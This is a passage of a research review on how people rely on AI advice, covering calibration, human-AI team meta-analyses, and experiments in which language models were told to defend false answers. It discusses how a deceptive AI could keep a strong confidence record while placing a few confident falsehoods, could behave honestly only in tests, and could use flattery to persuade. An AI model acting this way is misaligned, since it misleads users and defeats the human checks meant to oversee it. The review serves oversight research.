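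Under-reliance rose sharply when one AI agreed with a team's mistake. If a team began with a wrong answer, one AI repeated it and the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 60.7% of the time. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the teams may also have been counting votes, since two of the three answers matched. Counting votes worked well elsewhere, as agreement between the AIs was the most common reason for choosing an answer when teams revised, and every answer they chose for that reason was right. But it is unreliable when people and machines make the same mistakes. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up a right one more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% overall.

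Teams improved with practice. When their two AIs disagreed, their rate of picking the right one rose from 27% to 88% over the rounds. Each game had its own theme, so easier topics may account for some of the rise. Confidence scores helped little with these disagreements, because 90% from one AI did not mean the same as 90% from another. Teams that chose an answer by its confidence score were right only 52% of the time.

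### Less effort and too little reliance

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky showed participants the AI's view before asking for theirs. In the first stage of the experiment, 1,501 people each judged 30 factual statements from a database built on Wikipedia. For each statement, they saw an AI's estimate of the chance that it was true, could search the web, and then gave their own estimate. They were paid for accuracy and learned the truth after each statement.

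The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, without web access. Agarwal and colleagues adjusted its estimates so that about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely were true, and they told participants about this calibration. Participants therefore received honest advice with an informative confidence score, and had good reason to trust that score.

Participants judged 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost the same as they would have scored by copying the AI every time (73.3%). When the AI's estimate was 50%, they scored 62%, so their own knowledge and searching helped. But when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have scored higher by following it. In a second stage with 2,000 other people, accuracy was 68.9% without the AI's estimates and 72.3% with them. It reached 74.9% when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided only the rest.

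The AI's confidence also reduced effort. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when it put the chance at 50%. Some of that gap could be because those statements were easier, but the second stage is a fairer test because the same people judged some statements with the AI's estimates and others without. Seeing the estimates cut searching and time by roughly a tenth overall. Time fell by about seven seconds per statement when the AI's estimate was above 75%, but by only about one second when it was between 25% and 75%.

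This reduced effort did little harm. Agarwal and colleagues inferred what participants would have concluded from their own evidence alone. Those conclusions were measurably less accurate only when the AI was confident that a statement was false, and then by just under three percentage points. Making less effort is fairly harmless when the AI is honest, since its confident answers need less checking, but it would be harmful with an adviser that was confidently wrong.

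People checked less when the AI was confident, yet they gave its estimate too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the low weight mainly to people's overconfidence in their own judgment. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. In the researchers' statistical model, correcting this overconfidence raised predicted accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the tendency to undervalue the AI's estimates added only 0.1. An earlier study found the reverse in professional radiologists, who judged their own ability fairly well but gave too little weight to the AI. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own limits and distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it.

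The distinction matters if under-reliance is seen as a safeguard, because people who overrule an AI when they overrate their own judgment aren't detecting bad advice and will reject good advice too. If overconfidence is the cause, teaching them about the AI's weaknesses could worsen their under-reliance, and showing them their own record of mistakes might help more.

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated what would happen if people reacted in the same way to GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, with access to the web. The model alone matched the database's labels on 86.4% of a sample of statements. People who saw its estimates and made the final decision would score a predicted 83.0%, so their overrides would lower accuracy overall. This comparison probably understates the model's lead, because when the researchers checked 20 of the model's supposed errors by hand, they attributed 12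 to a wrong or ambiguous label.

### Explanations and added friction

Designers have tried to improve people's judgement of AI advice by having the system give its reasons. The early results were mixed. Gor and colleagues review experiments in which explanations made people defer to an AI instead of examining its answer, and others in which explanations helped because they revealed where the AI might fail. (Explanations written to mislead are a separate matter, and later experiments test them directly.)

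Gor and colleagues scored the AI explanations from the quizbowl tournaments on 57 features to see which ones predicted that an answer was right and which predicted that a team of experienced players would choose it. The best predictors of a right answer were GPT-4o's ratings of the quality of the reasoning. Its rating of the understanding of the question shown in the explanation, for instance, predicted correctness 76% of the time. The teams' choices followed more superficial features, such as quotation marks and wording similar to the question's. Only one feature, whether the explanation cited specific clues as evidence, ranked high as a predictor of both.

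In one match, an agent agreed with a team's answer with 95% confidence, while another agent gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players switched to the second answer because its explanation cited the text of the question, and that answer was correct. Across the tournaments, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues. Gor and colleagues caution that they only observed these choices. The agents that cited evidence may also have been better agents or have faced easier questions.

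A more forceful approach is to make people think before they can accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several of these "cognitive forcing functions" in 2021. One made people decide before the AI's suggestion appeared, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. These designs reduced over-reliance more than showing people an explanation did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

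It has since become routine in experiments for participants to answer before they see the AI's advice, which makes the benefit of answering first hard to measure. The separate studies by Fregosi, Li, Gor and Wu and their colleagues required it of everyone, and Agarwal and colleagues required it of no one, so none of these studies compared people who answered first with people who did not. Answering first does not by itself stop people from following wrong advice, since participants in Fregosi and colleagues' study wrote down their answers and still gave up right ones for wrong advice that came with high confidence.

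The step also takes effort, since people have to consider each question twice, and it may add little accuracy when the AI is honest. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that combining every participant's estimate with the AI's in the statistically best way would give 75.3% accuracy, compared with the 74.9% they achieved by letting the AI alone decide the cases it was confident about. Participants had seen the AI's estimates before making their own, so independent estimates might have added more. Even so, the best reason to ask people for a view on every case, or for approval of every step an AI agent takes, is that the AI may not be trustworthy. A company that trusted its AI would find either practice hard to justify.

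A company that adjusted its product to please users would also be tempted to make its AI sound more certain, whether or not it had become more accurate. Fregosi and colleagues asked participants to rate the usefulness of each piece of advice from 1 to 4. High-confidence advice averaged 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. Whether the confidence fitted the answer made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09).

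### When the adviser controls the warning

The largest gains in these experiments came from the AI's own warnings that it might be wrong. Li and Steyvers' participants did well because the AI expressed low confidence when it was likely to be wrong, and Agarwal and colleagues' participants worked harder when the AI was unsure. A deceptive AI could withhold these warnings, sounding certain when it is misleading people and hesitant when it is steering them away from a correct answer. The closest evidence comes from Fregosi and colleagues, who found that wrong answers given with high confidence drew people away from right answers more than any other set did. But those answers came from a script that had no goal, did not argue for its answers, and did not choose which questions to get wrong.

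An adviser that chose which wrong answers to give confidently could still keep an excellent record. Suppose it answers 100 questions and gets 66 right, all with high confidence. Of the 34 it gets wrong, it honestly expresses low confidence on 32 and expresses high confidence on the two that matter to its hidden objective. The AUC of its confidence is still 0.97, counting ties as half. Feedback on the other 98 questions would only strengthen a user's trust in its confidence.

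The arrangement that worked best for Agarwal and colleagues would be especially vulnerable, because people never see the cases the AI is confident about. A second AI could check the first, but only if it didn't share the first one's aim or blind spots. Designers can also avoid relying on a model's stated certainty. In the main experiment, Agarwal and colleagues calculated GPT-4o's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the words "true" and "false", then corrected the scores against known answers. Those scores would be harder for a model to fake than a confident tone. But the correction is based on averages over many statements, so a few confidently false answers would hardly change it.

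## Meta-analyses: do people and AI together outperform the better of the two?

The quizbowl teams did better with AI advice than they or their AI teammates could have done alone, while Agarwal and colleagues' participants did about as well as if they had copied the AI every time. Each experiment used its own task, participants and AI system, so neither shows what is typical. A meta-analysis pools many experiments to estimate the average effect and identify what makes it larger or smaller.

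Meta-analysts compare human-AI teams with two baselines. The first is people working alone, and a team that beats them shows human augmentation. The second is whichever of the two, human or AI, does better alone, and a team that beats this baseline achieves complementarity, also called synergy. Suppose people score 60% alone, the AI scores 80% alone and the team scores 75%. The team shows augmentation but not complementarity, because the AI is more accurate alone.

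Experiments measure performance on different scales, such as percentage correct or minutes taken, so meta-analysts convert each result to a common unit. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores, divided by how much individual scores typically vary:

g = J × (team average − baseline average) / standard deviation

J is slightly below 1 and corrects for small samples. If people alone average 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and teams average 66.4%, then g is about 0.64. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, the average team would outscore 74% of people working alone. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A negative g means the team did worse than the baseline.

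### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of the 5,126 papers found in the search, 74 were included, all published between January 2020 and June 2023. They reported 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, because many experiments had several conditions. Teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

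| | Effect sizes | Team against human alone | Team against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 370 | 0.64 | −0.23 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| Human stronger alone | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | 0.65 | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

(When humans are stronger, the two baselines are the same. The figures of 0.40 and 0.46 differ because the statistical models estimate them jointly with the other row. When Vaccaro and colleagues analysed these experiments separately, both came to 0.39.)

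The effects varied widely around the average. For synergy, I², the estimated share of variation between results beyond what chance differences between samples would produce, was 97.7%. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects was about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average loss. If those effects follow a bell curve, about four in ten are gains. This fits the raw results for decision tasks scored on accuracy, where the team beat both partners in 44% of comparisons.

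The result depended most on whether the person or the AI was stronger. The AI was stronger in two thirds of the comparisons, so the overall average of −0.23 partly reflects which tasks researchers chose. The average could have been positive if they had chosen more tasks at which people outperformed the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), who used the same interface and equally accurate AI advice for different tasks. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone, close to the average for human lie detection, while the AI scored 73% and the team 69%. When people classified images of birds, they scored 81% alone, while the AI again scored 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, but they did not test this explanation,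 and the two tasks differ in other ways.

Results also showed a statistically significant difference between decision and creation tasks, but the gain on creation tasks was not distinguishable from zero. In decision tasks, people chose between options or gave a number, and usually both they and the AI answered the whole question. In creation tasks, such as writing, people could supply ideas while the AI filled in routine material.

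### Feedback and explanations

Neither confidence scores nor explanations made a significant difference to synergy in the 2024 analysis. Li and Steyvers had found that people benefited greatly from informative confidence scores, but their participants learned the correct answer after every judgement. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions with such feedback. The typical study was a single session of about 30 questions, with no practice or feedback.

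Studies with feedback had an average g of 0.12 against the better partner, compared with −0.17 for studies without it, though the 95% interval for the difference just included zero. The difference was larger when the AI gave explanations, with g at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can learn whether the AI is reliable. But only 24 effect sizes came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and no study in the set randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. People also learn from feedback only about the errors it reveals, so it would give little protection against deception on questions whose correct answers they never find out.

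### An automated successor

The 2024 analysis covered few systems like today's chatbots. Its successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), includes only experiments with generative AI and is updated automatically as new ones appear. AI agents did nearly all the work. The researchers first assembled 1,759 records from two databases and 12 earlier reviews. For every paper the agents accepted, they then looked up the papers it cited and the papers that cited it, repeating the process until they had 15,495 records. The agents kept 2,403 after reading titles and abstracts, and 420 after reading the full papers. From these they extracted average scores, standard deviations and numbers of participants, and coded features such as the type of task.

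Unlike the previous meta-analysis, this one did not require papers to report how the AI performed alone, so it had far fewer effect sizes for comparing teams with the better partner. Teams of people and AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61), based on 1,955 effect sizes. They did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18), based on 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments.

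The researchers checked the agents' work on 30 papers at each of three stages, which they describe as a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability. They also had Claude Fable 5.1, a model from a different developer, check another 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the agents' screening decisions and 83% of their decisions on full papers, where the differences arose because it couldn't open the text. It found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size. This is encouraging, but finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in as many as one paper in ten, and two AI systems may make the same mistake.

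The 0.53 figure may also be too high, since smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when researchers leave disappointing small studies unpublished. Evidence of the same problem in the comparison with the better partner was weaker and not statistically significant. Removing eight outlying experiments from that comparison reduced the loss to −0.20.

The 2026 analysis includes only studies of generative AI, so it cannot show whether generative AI works better in teams than older AI does. Comparing it with the 2024 analysis gives only a rough indication. Their estimates of the loss, −0.23 and −0.35, have widely overlapping intervals, so they provide no good evidence that the problem has become worse, and they do not suggest that it is disappearing. The newer experiments do not support a trend towards better teams, although average synergy in the 2024 analysis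 rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in 2023.

Variation remained high, with I² at 92.9% for the comparison with people alone and 93.8% for the comparison with the better partner. AI again helped people more when it was the stronger partner. It outperformed people mainly on decision tasks, while the two performed about equally well on creation tasks. Teams did better on both comparisons when people and AI handled different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis had only four effect sizes of this kind, too few to show a clear benefit. One came from a system by Hemmer and colleagues (2023) that classified an image when it was more confident than it predicted a person would be, and passed the rest to people. Together, people and the AI were right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone.

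In the 2026 analysis, explanations were also associated with larger gains over people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat all these patterns as exploratory. They tested each feature separately, so a feature may appear to help only because the experiments that used it also differed in other ways.

People working with a generative model can do worse than the model alone. In a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), physicians scored 74% on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

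### Accuracy is not vigilance

In these experiments, people on average added little to a stronger AI, and often made its answers worse. These results don't establish whether people could catch a deceptive AI, because the experiments mostly tested advisers that were not trying to mislead anyone. They also mostly measured overall performance, rather than how often people noticed that something was wrong.

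In the hotel review task, the AI was right 73% of the time and the team 69%. A team would get that result if it caught none of the AI's errors and wrongly overrode 5.5% of its right answers, or if it corrected half of the errors and wrongly overrode 24% of the right answers. The team's accuracy therefore doesn't show how likely it is to stop a false answer. The bird task is more informative, because a team can't raise accuracy from the AI's 73% to 90% without correcting at least 63% of the AI's errors.

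Output can improve on average and still contain many errors. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of clinicians who worked with language models. Documentation quality improved, but factual error rates were still about 26% to 36%.

Researchers learn more about vigilance when they report separately what people do when the AI is wrong. In a mammogram experiment (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023, also cited by Margondai and colleagues), radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave incorrect suggestions. More experienced radiologists were also affected, but less.

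*EduPanel* (2026) also measures false alarms. Experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They could tell wrong output from right much better than people can tell lies from truths, though they missed more than half of the errors. Their disagreement had little visible effect on their own ratings, which they changed in 21% of cases after a planted error and 17% after a correct assessment. Margondai and colleagues recommend that organisations plant errors in this way to test whether their human reviewers are really checking. Experiments on human-AI teams could usefully do the same, although randomly planted errors are easier to catch than errors chosen to escape notice.

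### Rare errors that do great harm

A human check that lowers average accuracy can still be worth having if the errors it catches would do enough harm. Vaccaro and colleagues made this argument themselves in 2024, using radiology and bail decisions as examples. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents, whose mistaken actions may be irreversible.

Suppose an AI gives 10,000 answers, of which 500 contain ordinary errors and 10 contain dangerous ones. A reviewer corrects four of the dangerous errors but introduces 200 more ordinary errors than they correct. Accuracy falls from 94.9% to 92.9%, which would count as a loss in a meta-analysis. The review is still worthwhile if a dangerous error does more than 50 times as much harm as an ordinary one, leaving aside the reviewer's time. If the reviewer corrects only one dangerous error, the threshold rises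 to 200 times.

The lower catch rate is a realistic worry because people are worse at finding rare things. In one of the studies in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled data missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10% of the cases. Combining several people's judgements did not solve the problem, because most of them missed the targets too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) concludes that checking AI may therefore become more expensive as accuracy improves and errors become rarer. It cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that supervisors have to be paid more to stay vigilant when an AI is more accurate.

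One response is to concentrate checking on the answers that could do harm. If all 10 dangerous errors are among 1,000 high-stakes answers, a reviewer who reads only those might spoil 20 answers on balance instead of 200. If the reviewer corrected four dangerous errors, the review would do more good than harm as long as each did more than five times the harm of an ordinary error. Reviewers could also spend longer on each answer, and would encounter dangerous errors ten times as often. But someone would have to know in advance which answers could do harm, and a deceptive AI might place its false answers elsewhere.

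Deception also weakens the case for removing the person whenever the AI scores higher alone than the team does. Comparing the team with the better partner assumes that the AI will keep performing as it did in the experiment. If an AI with a hidden objective is honest only in tests, its test score overstates how well it performs without supervision, and the comparison overstates how much a human check reduces performance.

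## Experiments in which the AI argues for a false answer

Most of the AI advisers in the experiments so far made honest mistakes, or gave scripted wrong answers without defending them. A deceptive adviser can also argue for a false answer and reply to objections. Researchers study this by instructing a language model to defend an answer they know is wrong, and measuring how far people come to accept it.

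### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had an AI argue for false answers in four preregistered experiments, meaning they published their hypotheses and planned analyses before analysing the data. They wrote 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. One asks whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water. (It goes down.) In a separate test, 90 students got 47% of the questions right, slightly worse than guessing.

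Participants first answered all 30 questions alone and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" in text chats of up to five minutes, and answered each one again. The advisor was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth, both from OpenAI. Its instructions gave it an answer to defend and allowed it to lie.

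In the first four conversations, the adviser built a track record by defending the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. It agreed with the participant's first answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two, so its record was unrelated to how agreeable it was. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and the main measure was how many participants switched to its answer.

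In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. They had felt unsure about the fifth question, with an average confidence of 21%. An adviser that had always been right persuaded 95% of them to switch, and one that had always been wrong still persuaded 61%. Jones and colleagues estimated that only about 40% would have changed such an uncertain answer anyway. In the second experiment, 128 other students had the same kinds of conversation but never learned the right answers. About nine in ten switched in every group, regardless of the adviser's record.

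The third experiment, with 420 students, made the adviser's job harder. The fifth question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the adviser always had to argue for a false answer. Unlike in the first two experiments, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not. Some students received a one-line hint instead of a conversation.

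| Share who switched to the adviser's answer | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure students, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure students, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident students, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Confident students, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| Confident students, hint only, feedback | 25% | – | 6% |
| Confident students, hint only, no feedback | 19% | – | 16% |

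With feedback, confident students followed the helpful adviser 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance. The adviser therefore lost little or no influence after four wrong answers in a row unless someone told the students that the answers were wrong.

### What feedback teaches

Feedback made people more suspicious of an adviser that was always wrong, but there is little evidence that it helped them recognise a false argument. In the last conversation of the first experiment, the adviser argued for the true answer with about half the students and for a false one with the rest. The students accepted 76% of the true answers and 82% of the false ones, not a reliable difference. Their accuracy was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it, while their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%.

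Feedback may even help a deceiver. Everyone in the third experiment began the last conversation nearly certain of a correct answer. Among students whose adviser had been right four times in a row, 67% gave up their answer if feedback had confirmed the adviser's record, compared with 38% if it had not. Each figure comes from only about 50 people, but the 29-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A system with a hidden objective could earn the same trust by lying only rarely.

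Jones and colleagues emphasise instead that trust in the AI started high and was mostly lost rather than gained. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation, before it had any record. After four right answers it persuaded 90%, which was not a significant rise. However, the 83% came mostly from conversations in which GPT-5 was defending the truth. Jones and colleagues also compared conversations with an even mix of true and false answers, and there the rate rose from 74% to 90%, although they had not planned this comparison in advance. A good record probably adds some trust, but a new user may already trust the system enough to be deceived.

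The students also struggled to tell deception from error. After the first experiment, those with the always-wrong adviser rated two explanations for its false statements on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave 5.7 to the explanation that it had made mistakes and 5.9 to the explanation that someone had instructed it to mislead them. The distinction matters because a user who thinks an adviser is bad at physics may still trust it on other subjects, while one who thinks it is lying has reason to doubt everything it says.

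People followed the adviser even when they had a low opinion of it, which is the gap between trust and reliance that Lee and See described. The same students rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at only 2.5 out of 7, although 61% of them had just followed it. Without feedback, students in the second experiment could tell to some extent that the always-wrong adviser made more false statements than the always-right one, but they followed both equally often.

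Students without feedback did reject some of the false answers. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, those who disagreed with the adviser accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. But the false answers did not make them trust the adviser less later. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

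### Bare hints and human advisers

The hints in the third experiment consisted of "The correct answer is" followed by one of the two options, with no reasons given, and students could not reply. Overall, 17% of students followed the final hint, compared with 42% who followed the adviser after a conversation, so most of the AI's influence came from what it wrote in the conversation rather than from the fact that an AI had recommended an answer. The adviser's record also affected whether students followed hints. When students received feedback, they followed hints from a helpful source 25% of the time and from an unhelpful one 6% of the time. People may therefore learn how useful a source's answers are in much the same way whether or not they converse with it.

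The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with people. Jones and colleagues recruited 386 adults in the United States through an online platform and asked some of them to advise the others. The human advisers had the same task as the AI, including defending false answers. Everyone who received advice also received feedback. Across all five conversations, participants ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was GPT-5 and 65% of the time when it was a person. In first conversations where the adviser and participant disagreed, the rates were 83% and 50%.

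GPT-5 also benefited more from a good record than human advisers did. In the last conversation, it persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, which were not significantly different. One likely reason is that the human advisers often couldn't explain the correct answers they were defending. When arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One human adviser claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long, and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for people.

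These human advisers were ordinary participants with no special knowledge, so the comparison does not show how GPT-5 would do against a physics teacher. It also shows that recognising an AI does little to protect people from being misled by it, since 94% of those who had talked to GPT-5 correctly judged afterwards that their adviser was an AI system.

### When true answers have an advantage

If false arguments are harder to defend than true ones, conversation could give people some protection against being misled. The signal detection measure d′ measures how well people distinguished false answers from true ones. Here the hit rate is the share of false answers people rejected, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true answers they rejected. The table includes only conversations in which the adviser disagreed with the person's first answer.

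| Adviser and setting | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, people unsure (first experiment, last question) | 76% | 82% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4.5, people confident (third experiment, early questions, no feedback) | 81% | 48% | 0.93 |
| Hint only, people confident (third experiment, early questions, no feedback) | 25% | 32% | −0.21 |
| GPT-5, people confident (fourth experiment, last question) | 78% | 63% | 0.44 |
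| Human adviser, people confident (fourth experiment, last question) | 65% | 33% | 0.83 |

Only people who were confident in their answers and had a conversation, rather than just seeing a hint, could distinguish true answers from false ones to some extent. Part of this ability was prior knowledge, because everyone given a false answer in these cases had started out with the right one. But true hints had no advantage over false ones, which suggests that the conversation also helped, perhaps by exposing contradictions in the argument for the false answer.

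The advantage was weaker for GPT-5 than for human advisers, although the difference was not statistically significant. Human advisers did worst when they had chosen the right answer themselves but had to argue for a false one, persuading only 26% of people. They persuaded 43% when they defended a false answer they had believed. People seem to find it hard to argue convincingly for something they think is false, and their awkwardness may help listeners in a way that a language model doesn't.

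Jones and colleagues also pooled the language-model conversations from all four experiments, using only those in which the adviser's record could not distort the comparison. True answers were about one percentage point more persuasive than false ones for someone who began 50% confident, and about 17 points more persuasive for someone who began 90% confident. Almost all of the 17-point advantage came from people who were initially right and became harder to persuade as their confidence rose.

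This protection covers few cases. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong, so only about 12% of first answers were both confident and right. People also tend to consult AI about things they don't know, where they are presumably less confident. Jones and colleagues propose testing whether a debate between two AIs would give the truth a larger advantage on questions like these.

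### Flattery and false statements

To find out what made the adviser persuasive, Jones and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, label the tactics in 3,563 conversations. Its labels agreed with those of human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with people accepting the AI's answer. The odds of acceptance were about 1.5 times as high in conversations that included it, after adjusting for the person's confidence and whether the answer was true.

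An adviser may praise someone who is already starting to agree, so flattery might follow agreement instead of causing it. Jones and colleagues therefore looked only at the adviser's first message and adjusted for how the person had opened the conversation. When that message contained flattery, the odds of success were about 2.5 times as high. This makes it more likely that flattery works, but only an experiment that varied it at random could show that it does. Flattery was also not essential, since GPT-5 remained very persuasive while flattering people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

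Appeals to authority were associated with failure to persuade, and phrases that acknowledged the other person's view were associated with it more strongly. Neither tactic predicted failure once the researchers controlled for the other tactics and the person's resistance, so some uses of these tactics may have been responses to people who were already resisting.

The advisers rarely relied on subtle deception. When a language model defended a false answer, it made at least one false statement in 94% of conversations, compared with 7% when it defended a true one. Only 1.4% of all conversations contained misleading statements without any false ones. Checking individual claims could therefore have exposed a false statement in most conversations where the model defended a false answer, but participants were told not to look anything up, and the researchers excluded those who admitted doing so.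 Human coders agreed least about which statements were misleading, so the labels may have missed some subtler cases.

GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoned the false answer it was supposed to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half the size it reaches on day 10. The right answer is day 9, and GPT-4.5 conceded this in 54% of the conversations in which it had to argue for day 5. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. The researchers had by then removed the sourdough question and five others that had produced many concessions, but GPT-4.5 had still conceded in 4.6% of its false-answer conversations on the remaining questions. If newer models follow instructions more reliably, users will less often benefit from such concessions.

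### Explanations attached to false labels

People often receive a single explanation from an AI system without discussing it. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested how much more persuasive a false claim becomes when the AI explains it. In the study, 589 people rated 20 news headlines each, for a total of 11,780 ratings, on a scale from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). After each rating, they saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their answer. Some people saw only a label saying that the headline was true or false, while others also saw an explanation. In both groups, some of the feedback was honest and some was deceptive.

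GPT-3 wrote the explanations by completing phrases such as "This is FALSE because". Danry and colleagues generated several for each headline and kept the most relevant and least repetitive ones. They reasoned that someone running a misinformation campaign would also select the best material.

The AI's false labels and deceptive explanations lowered belief in true headlines more than they raised belief in false ones. False labels without explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points on the five-point scale and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72 points.

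Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues, who had not preregistered this comparison, suggest that deceptive explanations may be more novel or emotional. Another possibility is that people's first ratings already leaned towards the truth, so honest explanations mostly confirmed what they thought. Jones and colleagues found a similar difference in their third experiment, where conversations moved people's confidence 53 points towards the adviser's answer when they had disagreed with the adviser, but not at all when they had agreed. In the disagreements alone, falsehoods were not reliably more persuasive than the truth.

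Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less when their logic was invalid than when it was valid, and they infer that training in logic could protect people. They called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was right. An invalid explanation might consist of accurate facts that have no bearing on the headline.

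The results for true headlines weaken that inference. If people had seen through the invalid explanations there too, they should have kept more of their belief in the headlines. Instead, their belief was an estimated 0.31 points lower, although the difference was not statistically significant. Valid logic also doesn't show that an explanation is honest, since a valid argument can start from an invented fact.

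### Explanations that sound like an expert

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) asked which kinds of explanation best keep people's trust in a wrong answer. They imagined an attacker who cannot change the AI's answer but can change how the system explains it, for example by tampering with its instructions. They showed 205 people 40 exam-style questions each. Every question came with an AI's answer and a short explanation written by Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, and the answer was wrong for 30 of the questions. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what it was based on.

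Across all cases, people trusted right answers 0.37 points more than wrong ones, so they had a limited ability to tell them apart. Fan and colleagues emphasise that trust was almost the same for wrong answers (4.53) as for right ones (4.59), but these averages include only the cases in which people said they had relied on the explanation, about 65% of them. Someone who spots an error is likely to say that they relied on their own knowledge, so this selection removes many of the cases in which people noticed an error.

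| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Relied on own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |

The average combines very different results across subject areas. People trusted wrong answers clearly less than right ones when the questions were easy or were about mathematics, politics or history. They trusted wrong answers more than right ones in medicine and business, and slightly more, by 0.20 points, on hard questions. This may be because few people can check a medical claim themselves, and because a wrong answer with a confident justification can sound better than a right one.

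Explanations that cited studies or statistics earned more trust than others in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone generally earned more trust than flattery or sympathy. Flattery may work better in a conversation, where the AI can tailor it to what the person has said, than in a one-off explanation. Fan and colleagues also ranked combinations of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout, but this ranking deserves less weight. There were 126 combinations, so each would have only about 49 ratings of wrong answers and 16 of right ones if the ratings were evenly spread. With so few ratings, some combinations would come out far ahead by luck.

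Fan and colleagues treat trust in a wrong answer as a sign that the attack succeeded, but they don't report whether participants would have chosen that answer themselves. The students in Jones and colleagues' study rated their always-wrong adviser as unreliable and still followed it, so trust ratings can be a poor guide to what people do.

### Who resists false arguments

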